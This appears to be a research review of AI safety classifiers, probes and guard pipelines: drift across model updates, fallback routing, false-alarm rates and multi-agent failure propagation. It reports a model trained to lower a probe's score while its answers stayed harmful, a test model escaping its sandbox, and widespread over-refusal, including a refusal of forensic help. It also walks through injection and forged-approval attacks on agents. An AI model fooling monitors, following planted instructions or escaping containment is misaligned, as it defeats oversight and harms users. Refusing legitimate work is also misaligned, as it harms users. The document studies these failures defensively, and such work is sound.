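Replacing one component can weaken the other, even if the other stays the same. Probes are the clearest case, because a new version of the general model may produce different activations for the same text. The probe would still return scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labelled examples arrive, which may take days or weeks.

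In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the internal representations of small Qwen models, then added noise to those representations to simulate a model update. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

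Random noise is a poor substitute for a real update, as Sahoo and colleagues partly concede. Their formula for random noise adds a separate error to each of 896 or more numbers. Together, these errors are about 60% as long as the original representation, which corresponds to a rotation of roughly 31 degrees rather than the roughly one degree they describe.

Real updates did much less damage in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have not yet had chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model that had learned to reason from text written by a stronger model. The test included harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and harmful questions with similar wording. AUC started at about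 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

The reasoning models' activations had nevertheless moved roughly 16 to 38 degrees from those of the base models, about as far as the random noise moved them in the simulation. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights. Further training seems to have moved them partly in other directions, which probably explains why its effect differed from that of the noise. Random noise shifts each item differently and can change their ranking.

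The probes' ranking of requests held up better than their threshold. At the same default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous with the base models, and 38% to 68% with the reasoning models. A developer who checked only AUC would have approved the move and missed this increase in false alarms. If another update lowered the scores instead, the probe would miss more harmful requests. Training a new probe on each successor would have raised AUC by only 0.006 to 0.033, so for these models resetting the threshold may matter more than retraining.

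Other results are less encouraging. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that probes trained on the chat versions of Mistral and Llama reached AUCs of only about 0.72 and 0.70 on the corresponding base models. This tested transfer from a later model to an earlier one, whereas developers usually need a probe to work on the next version. The paper also found almost no similarity between the weights of probes from four model families. A company that builds its next general model from a new base should therefore expect to train a new probe, as OpenAI does for each model.

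### When the detector helps to train the model

Developers can also break a detector by using its scores to train the general model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment on a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. The researchers trained the model to lower a probe's harmfulness score. When they left the probe unchanged, the activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but the answers remained about as harmful as before, so the improved scores would have misled an operator who relied on the probe.

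When the researchers updated the probe throughout training, the model gave far fewer harmful answers. It often reinterpreted requests instead of refusing them. For example, it answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. The information needed to distinguish harmful from harmless content was still in the activations. A probe fitted before the training could no longer detect it, but a newly trained one performed about as well as a probe trained on the original model. Developers who train this way therefore need to fit a new detector for live traffic and separately test whether the answers are harmful.

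### Updates to text classifiers

Text classifiers depend on what models write, though not on a particular model's activations. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on exchanges generated by a helpful-only model, so a later model with a different style may produce text unlike the training data.

A detector update can also give the general model more to do. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the launch version had blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Fable now answers many of these questions itself. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If the classifier misses one of those requests,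 Fable has to rely on its own training to refuse it.

OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, and found no material regressions with Astra. These tests catch old weaknesses that have come back, but they may miss a new gap between the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also tried variations of the known attacks and searched automatically for new ones. The search found more cybersecurity jailbreaks, and OpenAI added mitigations.

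### Whether a weaker model can safely take the request

A fallback changes the division of labour again, because it sends requests judged too risky for one model to a different model. Anthropic justifies this by saying that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so can't give a malicious user as much help. Fable 5's classifier doesn't have to separate dual-use questions from clearly harmful ones, since both trigger it. Opus 5 and its safeguards must then answer a student whose virus experiment is failing and refuse someone who wants a weapon.

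Rerouting a flagged request to Opus 5 adds little risk if the request faces the same safeguards as a direct one and Opus 5 gets no useful help from the earlier conversation. Anthropic already offers Opus 5 to the public, so an attacker could send it the same request directly. The second condition is less certain, because Opus 5 takes over in the same conversation and may receive what Fable has already written. An attacker might get Fable to plan the harmless-looking parts of a project, then have Opus 5 fill in a part that Fable's classifier flagged. Testing each model alone would not measure that risk.

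A fallback model's resistance to jailbreaks matters as well as its ability. OpenAI blocks flagged biology answers instead of rerouting them, but its models show that a capable model can still resist jailbreaks poorly. GPT-6 Luna is the smallest and cheapest of the three GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in September. With production safeguards off, it failed to refuse 26.2% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 2.7% for Astra. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Luna scored 49.1% and Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if Astra's refusals count as correct. Human virologists averaged 22.1%.

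Suppose a developer did send Astra's flagged requests to Luna, with no detector behind either model. If harm is proportional to the number of answers and to how much each one helps, the fallback is safer than letting the stronger model respond only if

help per answer from weaker model / help per answer from stronger model < stronger model's answer rate / weaker model's answer rate

With these jailbreak results, the right-hand side is 2.7 / 26.2, or about 0.10. Luna's answers would therefore have to be less than about a tenth as useful to an attacker as Astra's, and there is no reason to expect that from the virology scores. Refusing outright would give attackers less help than either choice, but would also turn away more legitimate users.

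Harm may not be proportional in this way. If a weapons project depends on something only the stronger model can do, the weaker model's answers may be useless, however many there are. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 is less able to carry out long research projects therefore supports using it as a fallback. But such a judgment applies only to particular versions. The later Opus 5.5 hands its own flagged biology requests to Opus 5, so a developer can't assume that the next model in a line will be as safe a fallback as the last.

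## What false alarms do to the rest of the pipeline

Developers can tolerate more false alarms when a flag leads to something milder than a refusal, such as an answer from a weaker model, provided that each false alarm does little harm. That assumption is reasonable for the topical classifiers in OpenAI's cascade, because the safety reasoner can still clear the exchange. It is less reliable when the flag itself decides which model answers. Claude Fable 5 is a good test case, because Anthropic launched it in June 2026 knowing that its classifiers would flag many harmless requests.

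### Why Anthropic made the classifiers so broad

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. A minor jailbreak then gets the attacker only into the margin, where few requests are dangerous. Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it covered almost every question. Anthropic said it did this because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", and because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

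Suppose a wider margin flags 100,000 more harmless questions and stops one more harmful answer. The wider margin is worth having if that harmful answer would do more than 100,000 times as much damage as giving someone an Opus answer instead of a Fable one. An answer that gave real help with a pandemic pathogen would easily do that much damage.

Other flags are harder to defend on these grounds. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but, by Anthropic's own account, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The change may have helped to get the controls lifted on June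 30.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic couldn't realistically have offered Fable with a fallback rate of 1% instead of about 5%, and that without the broad classifiers everyone would have had Opus all the time. This is a good argument for users whose requests rarely set off a flag, but a much weaker one for biologists, whose requests to Fable mostly ended up with Opus after an extra step.

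### Who received the false alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported a fallback in less than 5% of sessions, but that average can hide large differences between groups of users. If 4% of users worked in biology or security and every one of their sessions set off a flag, the overall rate would be about 4% even though nobody else ever had a session flagged.

Outside testing suggests that the flags were concentrated in certain subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June, tested the model on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between school biology and virology, but not the one between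 biology and mathematics.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, also before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. They sent the questions through the API without a fallback, so flagged questions got no answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share that Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
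| MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, rare disease diagnosis | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the text benchmarks. Fable missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals as misses, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain Fable's refusals.

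On RareBench, the classifiers blocked nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease in children, such as phenylketonuria, but fewer cases of autoimmune disease in adults. Results varied even within one disease, with Fable answering two of three Marfan syndrome cases and refusing the third. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the opening line that described the model as a decision support system for a physician, to test whether it had caused the refusals, but Fable still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases.

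### One false alarm, followed through

Suppose a teacher is using Fable in Claude's app to plan a term's lessons. In the fifth of 40 messages, she pastes in an exam question about natural selection in giraffes, one of the questions the classifiers blocked in the June test. Opus takes over and answers it, probably very well, so the false alarm seems to have done her no harm.

But the app leaves the conversation on Opus, so unless she switches back, her remaining 35 messages, about timetables and marking, go there too. Opus, the weaker model, would then write 36 of the 40 answers (90%) because the classifiers made a mistake on one message (2.5%).

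If she does switch back, the giraffe question is still in the conversation and the classifiers read it again. A second flag is more likely than the first was, because the detector has already made this mistake on this text. She can edit the earlier message, but in a long conversation she may have to guess which message caused the flag. Current guard models would not help her much. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, asked 18 of them to quote the passage that justified each verdict. The best one scored between 84 and 88 out of 100 on the verdicts but only 12 to 15 on the quotations.

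A false alarm can also cost money. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and charges separately for the Opus answer. At Fable's price of $10 per million input tokens, a flag on a 200,000-token conversation could cost about $2 before Opus answers. Anthropic charges for these early blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also charges for early blocks by its distillation and AI-development classifiers, and says these three categories have its lowest false-alarm rates. It does not charge for early blocks in cybersecurity.

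False alarms disrupt long automated jobs more than chats, because a flag anywhere in the job can affect everything after it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had harmless sessions stop partway through a task. Anthropic's own tests give an idea of how much performance drops when the job continues on Opus instead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding exercises, 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, Mythos 5 (the same model without those safeguards) scored 88%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

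Those figures allow a rough estimate. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the trials without a fallback, then

score on trials with a fallback = (84.3 − 0.791 × 88) / 0.209 ≈ 70%

This is well below what Opus scored on the whole test. The flagged exercises may have been harder. A model may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished job from another model, and if so, the fallback lowers performance by more than the difference between the two models would suggest.

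### Flags set off by somebody else's text

Fable's classifiers also check material that the user didn't write, because harmful content can arrive in a file as easily as in a message. As a result, anyone who writes a web page or shared document that the model will read can include text that a detector is likely to flag. The user's harmless request then gets a weaker model or no answer. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated the general idea by using detectors' false alarms to deny service to legitimate users.

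Disrupting a service this way is easier than a jailbreak because the attacker only has to set off the detector, rather than get a harmful answer past both the detector and the general model. A wide safety margin makes the detector even easier to set off. The detector may be right that the planted passage is dangerous, in which case the mistake is treating the user's request as dangerous too.

An orchestrator could limit the damage by checking each source separately, dropping the one that caused the flag, and rerunning the request without it. That would take more detector calls, and the detector would have to check each source without the context of the others.

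### The August update

The update of August 6, 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic first wrote a new constitution for the classifier that described harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts, then used it to produce new training data. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development.

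The 85% drop applies only to biology fallbacks, so the effect on all fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology caused 60% of the fallbacks in a chat app, the total would fall by about half. If it caused 10% in a coding tool, the total would fall by less than a tenth. The update also reached Anthropic's own apps and platform before it reached customers using Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

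The announcement includes no miss rate for either version of the classifier, only a statement that the new one still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. When Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in 2025, it did publish figures for the harmful requests they stopped.

Without a miss rate, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from flagging less readily. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, 20 of them truly harmful, and the new one flags 1,500. If the 1,500 include all 20, the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. If they include only 10, the share still rises, to about 0.7%, but half of the harmful requests that the old classifier caught now get through. Users would see 85% fewer fallbacks in both cases.

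In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with further changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but is still more likely than Opus 5 to trigger its safeguards. Because the new model was better at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it while the company works on the classifiers. A developer that handles each gain in ability this way may have to reduce false alarms again after every release.

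### How often other guard models flag harmless text

Fable's classifiers were broad by design, but downloadable guard models also raise many false alarms. The rate depends heavily on the text. *PGuard* (2026) tested a new family of detectors on real harmless traffic, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard on ordinary instructions and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks.

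| Detector | Harmless text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, several versions | Real text queries | 3.7% to 5.1% |
| PGuard, several versions | Real queries with images | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Llama Guard | Ordinary instructions | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench, 1,000 prompts | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian | Prompts with one suspicious word | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian | Prompts with three suspicious words | 10.6% |

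Results on real traffic matter most to an operator. PGuard flagged fewer of these queries than Qwen3Guard, but even a 4% false-alarm rate would mean 40,000 wrong flags a day on a service that handles a million exchanges daily. Anthropic's January system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic, but it covered far fewer kinds of harm.

A less settled result comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who ran 400 OR-Bench prompts through a pipeline with an eight-billion-parameter guard model and got no answer to 35% of them. They counted refusals by the general model as well as the detector, because the user gets no answer either way, so their figure isn't comparable with Llama Guard's 2.2%. Operators should measure false alarms on their own traffic, for both the detector and the complete pipeline.

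Suspicious words seem to be one cause of false alarms. Granite Guardian's false-alarm rate rose sixfold as the number of suspicious words in harmless prompts went from one to three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. Security staff and doctors routinely use such words, so they will tend to get more false alarms than the average user.

### Benchmarks that measured two models at once

Fallbacks also misled independent testers who were trying to measure Fable in June, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a separate log recorded each switch to Opus, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

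Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus.

Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one with Opus answering whatever Fable refused and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The difference is about 38 points, so Opus must have correctly answered at least that share of the questions.

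Both scores are accurate, but the first applies to customers with fallback switched on and the second to those without it. Neither measures Fable's own ability. Okonkwo and colleagues tried to measure that by excluding the questions Fable refused, which raised its MedQA score from 79.7% to 96.6%, slightly above the other models' scores. But those scores included the questions Fable had refused, so the comparison isn't like for like. All these results may also go out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model, as it did in August.

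### When the blocked user is a defender

In security work, a false alarm can delay people who are responding to an attack. Bianco (2026) describes a case from July in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos. An unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested without its usual guardrails escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its main cloud-based language model for help with the forensic investigation, the model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions.

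Bianco concludes that defenders face a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid by running open models themselves. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready. The argument deserves some caution because Cisco sells security products and has an interest in how companies choose their defences. Bianco also doesn't say how long the delay was, or whether a detector or the model's own training caused the refusal. The case is good evidence that refusals can hinder an emergency response, but weaker evidence against separate detectors.

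A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that Fable requests were often sent to Opus 4.8 because they contained routine defensive terms, including CVEs (the standard identifiers for known software flaws). The practitioner read Anthropic's 5% figure as a false-alarm rate and reported far more false alarms in practice. Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions with a trigger, so a security team could see a much higher rate without contradicting it.

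Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 suggests another problem with false alarms. When a user moves to a self-hosted model after a false alarm, the provider can no longer monitor that user's traffic with its detectors. A classifier that drives enough people away can therefore reduce how much misuse anyone detects.

### Whether to tell the user

With the safeguards described so far, users knew that something had happened, but Fable also launched with one they could not see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original system card on this safeguard. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying small changes to its weights. Fable would still answer, and the user would get no notice.

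Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologized and reversed the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests of this kind would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's case for hidden safeguards was partly about false alarms. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false alarms. Mowshowitz explains that if every flag produces a notice, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The developer then has to block a wider range of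 requests to compensate, which causes more false alarms for honest users.

The argument for telling users when a safeguard intervenes is that hidden interventions make every poor answer suspect. Suppose 5% of Fable's ordinary answers are poor. If the safeguard weakens 0.03% of all answers, it accounts for fewer than one in 100 of the poor ones. But for a specialist who triggers it with 10% of her requests, it accounts for about two-thirds of her poor answers, and she can't tell which. Mowshowitz thinks openly switching ten times as many requests would do less harm than this doubt. Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity, and wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic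 behavior.

The case for notifying users is stronger, mainly because of the harm a false alarm does when nobody knows about it. Users who see a switch to Opus can edit the request, ask elsewhere or report the mistake. If the answer is weakened without notice, they may build on it, and the developer loses one of its main ways of finding false alarms because users can't report errors they don't know about. An independent tester would have no log to search.

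Notifying users when a request is flagged still makes the classifier easier to probe. One way Anthropic discourages probing is by charging for early blocks. That charge now applies to requests about AI development, so an honest developer also pays it when the classifier wrongly flags a request.

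## How failures spread when the model uses tools or other agents

In a chat service, harmful text that the detector misses usually does its harm when a user reads it. An agent that calls tools can also put that text in an email, save it to a memory that later sessions will load, or give it to another agent as background. The components that receive the text often have no record of how it was checked and may treat it as safe.

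### From a comment on a web page to an email

Suppose a residents' association uses an assistant made up of a research agent, a writing agent and a reviewing agent. The secretary asks it to find out about a planned road closure and email a summary to the 800 members. The research agent opens a local news page, where a stranger has left a comment that gives a councillor's home address and urges readers to turn up there at night. The comment also falsely claims that the secretary has approved sending the membership list to an outside address. The detector does not flag either part of the comment.

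| Step | What the component relies on without checking |
|---|---|
| 1. The orchestrator gives the page to the research agent | The detector's "safe" verdict |
| 2. The research agent summarizes the page, without mentioning that some of it came from a comment | The page, as if a reporter had written all of it |
| 3. The orchestrator saves the summary to memory | The research agent, because its output comes from inside the system |
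| 4. The writing agent puts the address in the newsletter and prepares a second email with the membership list attached | The summary, as a true account of the page and of the secretary's wishes |
| 5. The reviewing agent compares both emails with the summary, finds that they match, and approves them | The same summary, which it uses as evidence |
| 6. The email tool sends both | The reviewing agent's approval |

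The checks in this task were not independent, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. The reviewing agent worked from a summary that existed only because of the detector's mistake, yet a log would show a clean verdict, a review and an approval, which looks like several layers of checking. The summary also stays in the assistant's memory after the task ends. Even if the news site deletes the comment the next day, next month's newsletter may draw on the saved address and the false approval.

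*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps locate the fault. Content can pass safely between components unless it gains more trust, authority, capability or lasting storage than their connection is meant to allow, which the paper calls an isolation violation. The research agent could therefore have safely quoted the comment as a comment. The violation occurred when an outsider's claim lost its source and the other agents acted on it.

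*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that investigators need to trace both the path the content took and the decisions that let it trigger an action. In the example, cleaning the memory would remove the content, but the email tool would still send whatever the reviewing agent approved.

### What a summary leaves out

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how often a summary drops the warning signs in its source. They used the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, in which a lead agent can hand work to sub-agents. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder in which the researchers had planted forged records. Each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had.

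In one Claude Code test, when Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line all 180 times and gave the forged answer once. When it relied on reports from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it gave the forged answer 75 of 180 times. Haiku reported the missing line in only 96 cases. Opus gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). When another copy of Opus 5 did the reading, the system made no errors, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failures.

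The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. Haiku alone gave the forged answer 136 times, so the pair did much better than its weaker member, though far worse than Opus.

An agent that only combines other agents' reports may be unable to detect a problem. In a simulated chain, five models repeated a corrupted agent's error in 751 of 757 trials. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials. In a smaller test with a real agent system, adding a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable cut forged answers from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

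Wang and Mannby tested false facts rather than harmful content, and deliberately built forgeries that a careful reader could catch. The lead agent in Codex failed 172 times out of 180 against a more convincing type of forgery, without delegating anything. Still, a detector that reads only an agent's summary is in much the same position as Opus reading Haiku's report. The orchestrator can also send the detector the source, but the detector then has more text to process.

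### How far harmful content travels

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) followed attacks through NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarizes what it finds, reflects on the summary and writes a final report. In 2,310 runs, they scored the risk from 0 to 1 at each of the three writing stages. When the attack was in the user's request, average risk rose from 0.42 at the first stage to 0.44 at the last. When it was in retrieved text, average risk fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

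A harmful request sets the topic of the report, so every stage works on it. Planted text is often off topic, and later stages may edit it out. That probably explains much of the difference, but the two groups of attacks also had different aims. Many of the requests were for help making illegal drugs, while the planted text was meant to add phishing links or false figures, among other things.

A separate experiment used 2,200 harmful requests, all disguised as scientific topics, with 200 in each of 11 categories such as hate, violence and criminal planning. The researchers ran the requests once without extra defences, and once with safety rules in the prompts of the two earlier writing stages and a small version of Qwen3Guard at the final stage. With these defences, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 reports to about 81.

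They also measured how far each attack spread:

propagation rate = stages where the attack succeeded / all stages in the workflow

If harmful material appears in four of five stages, the rate is 80%. The average rate fell in every category once the defences were on. The detector ran only at the final stage, so the prompt rules probably account for most of the earlier reduction. The 3.7% reflects both defences together and shouldn't be credited to the detector alone. The measurements are also rough, since the three language models that the researchers considered as judges agreed only 66% of the time.

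Damage depends on where the bad information enters. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, built a simulated financial service with seven agents and corrupted one or more at a time. They compared each run with a clean run of the same request:

harm amplification = change in all agents' outputs / change in the corrupted agents' outputs

When the risk-assessment agent was made to understate risks, 88% of attacks succeeded and the amplification was 4.6. When the financial analyst agent was made to report false numbers, 44% succeeded and the amplification was 3.4. Later agents treated the risk rating as evidence that a request was legitimate, so one false rating changed several decisions. Amplification counts any departure from the run without an attack, including different wording, so 4.6 doesn't mean 4.6 times the financial loss.

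Rahman and colleagues' guard, which compares each agent's output with its task and its tool results, cut the attack success rate in the risk-assessment case from 88% to 50%. However, the share of harmless requests it let through fell from 100% to 56%, and token use more than doubled. An existing guard, LlamaFirewall, cut attack success to 36% and let through 76% of harmless requests. The new guard was far more effective when the attack corrupted information that several agents shared, cutting the success rate from about 71% to 5%.

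Ordinary guard models can also help in systems that use tools or other agents. *PropGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, WildGuard, ThinkGuard and Qwen3Guard all did better than no defence. But they judge one message or agent at a time, so they can flag a harmful email and still leave in place the contaminated memory that produced it.

### Moderation by a team of agents

Developers can also divide moderation itself among agents. In *Agentic Moderation*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) designed a team of agents to protect general models that read images as well as text.

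| Agent | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The user's text and image | Assigns the request to one of 45 policy categories and chooses to block, reframe or forward it. Unless it blocks the request, it adds advice on what the answer should and shouldn't contain |
| Responder (the general model) | The request, with the Shield's choice and advice | Writes an answer |
| Evaluator | The request and the answer | Labels the answer as a refusal, a completion or a failure to follow the request, and scores completed answers |
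| Reflector | The request, the Shield's advice and the answer | Describes any safety problem and a fix, which go back to the Responder for another attempt |

The Shield's advice is only text in a prompt, and the Responder can follow it loosely. In one example, a user asked for tools to generate fake business transactions. The Shield labelled the request as fraud and advised an educational answer. The Responder still suggested software for making realistic invoices and purchase orders, with a warning to use it lawfully.

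If the Shield picks the wrong category, the wrong advice goes to both the Responder and the Reflector, which is supposed to catch the Responder's errors. Giving the Reflector the original policy would make its check less dependent on the Shield.

Ren and colleagues tested four general models on samples from five sets of attacks. The table compares each model alone with the same model plus the Shield and the Reflector.

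| General model | Harmful answers | Irrelevant or confused answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 68% to 53% | 17% to 17% | 15% to 30% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 71% to 63% | 9% to 9% | 20% to 28% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% to 63% | 12% to 5% | 25% to 33% |
| Llama | 6% to 23% | 73% to 39% | 21% to 38% |

The paper's abstract reports that successful attacks fell by 7% to 19%, but these results don't support that for every model. Harmful answers fell for the two LLaVA models, stayed level for Qwen and nearly quadrupled for Llama. The simple average across the four models fell from 52% to 50.5%. On its own, Llama had mostly given irrelevant answers to the attacks. The extra guidance seems to have made its answers more coherent, and some of those coherent answers were harmful.

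The additional agents took little time. The Shield took about 0.015 seconds and the Reflector about 1.5 seconds, while generating an answer took 9.5 seconds on average.

### Checking tool calls before they run

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on platforms that businesses use, with 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. About a third of the tasks included a complication, such as missing data or instructions planted in a tool's reply. The researchers ran the agents on three platforms but added guards on only one, LlamaIndex.

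Before each tool call, three guards check whether the call's details are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant. If any check fails, the agent gets feedback and can retry up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

Without the guards, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 tasks and failed 151. With them, it completed 30 of the tasks it had failed, but failed two it had completed. That is a good tradeoff, although the other 121 failures remained. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead of using the guards raised Opus's score by only 0.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the guards, helped write the tasks and graded the results, so the guards and the grader may have made some of the same mistakes.

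These guards check for incorrect tool calls, not harmful content. They would probably pass the newsletter with the councillor's address in it, because the writing agent chose the right tool, recipients and format.

### A verdict is an opinion, and authority is a permission

A detector's "safe" or a reviewing agent's "approved" is an assessment and doesn't grant authority to act. Software grants that authority by accepting a credential or allowing a type of action. The association's email tool treated the reviewing agent's assessment as authority, so deceiving one model was enough to get the membership list sent.

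Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, separated the two in an experiment. Their pipeline had a Supervisor that routed tasks, a Researcher that gathered information, a Validator that approved or rejected each task, and an Executor that could change a database of email records. The team ran 60 tasks, of which 36 were permitted and 24 were not, three times each.

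One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every forbidden task. The Executor was then required to check for a signed token, valid once and only for that task, and to look the action up in a separate policy. With these two checks, it carried out none of the forbidden tasks, even though the Validator still approved everything.

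In this test, the policy check alone stopped every forbidden task. The token check alone stopped none, because the attacker held the signing key and could produce valid tokens. A signature proves only that somebody with the key issued an approval, not that the action is allowed. Tokens should be more useful against an attacker without the key, but the researchers didn't test that case.

The first policy got a perfect score, but it copied the correct answers for the 60 tasks, so it tested whether the software would enforce a policy, not whether anyone could write a good one. The researchers then wrote a short list of permitted actions without using those answers. This list also stopped every forbidden task, but the researchers had written the tasks too.

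In another attack, similar to the comment on the news page, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The Validator approved none of the forbidden tasks, but the forgery led it to reject 49% of the permitted ones. Authorization can't correct those rejections, because it can only block actions that the Validator has approved. Adding an Observer, which removed claims of earlier approval before the Validator read the text, reduced the wrongful rejections to 7%. The Validator then approved about 4% of the forbidden tasks, but the policy check stopped all of them. The forged approvals were blatant, so the Observer might do worse against subtler ones.

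### What permissions and isolation can contain

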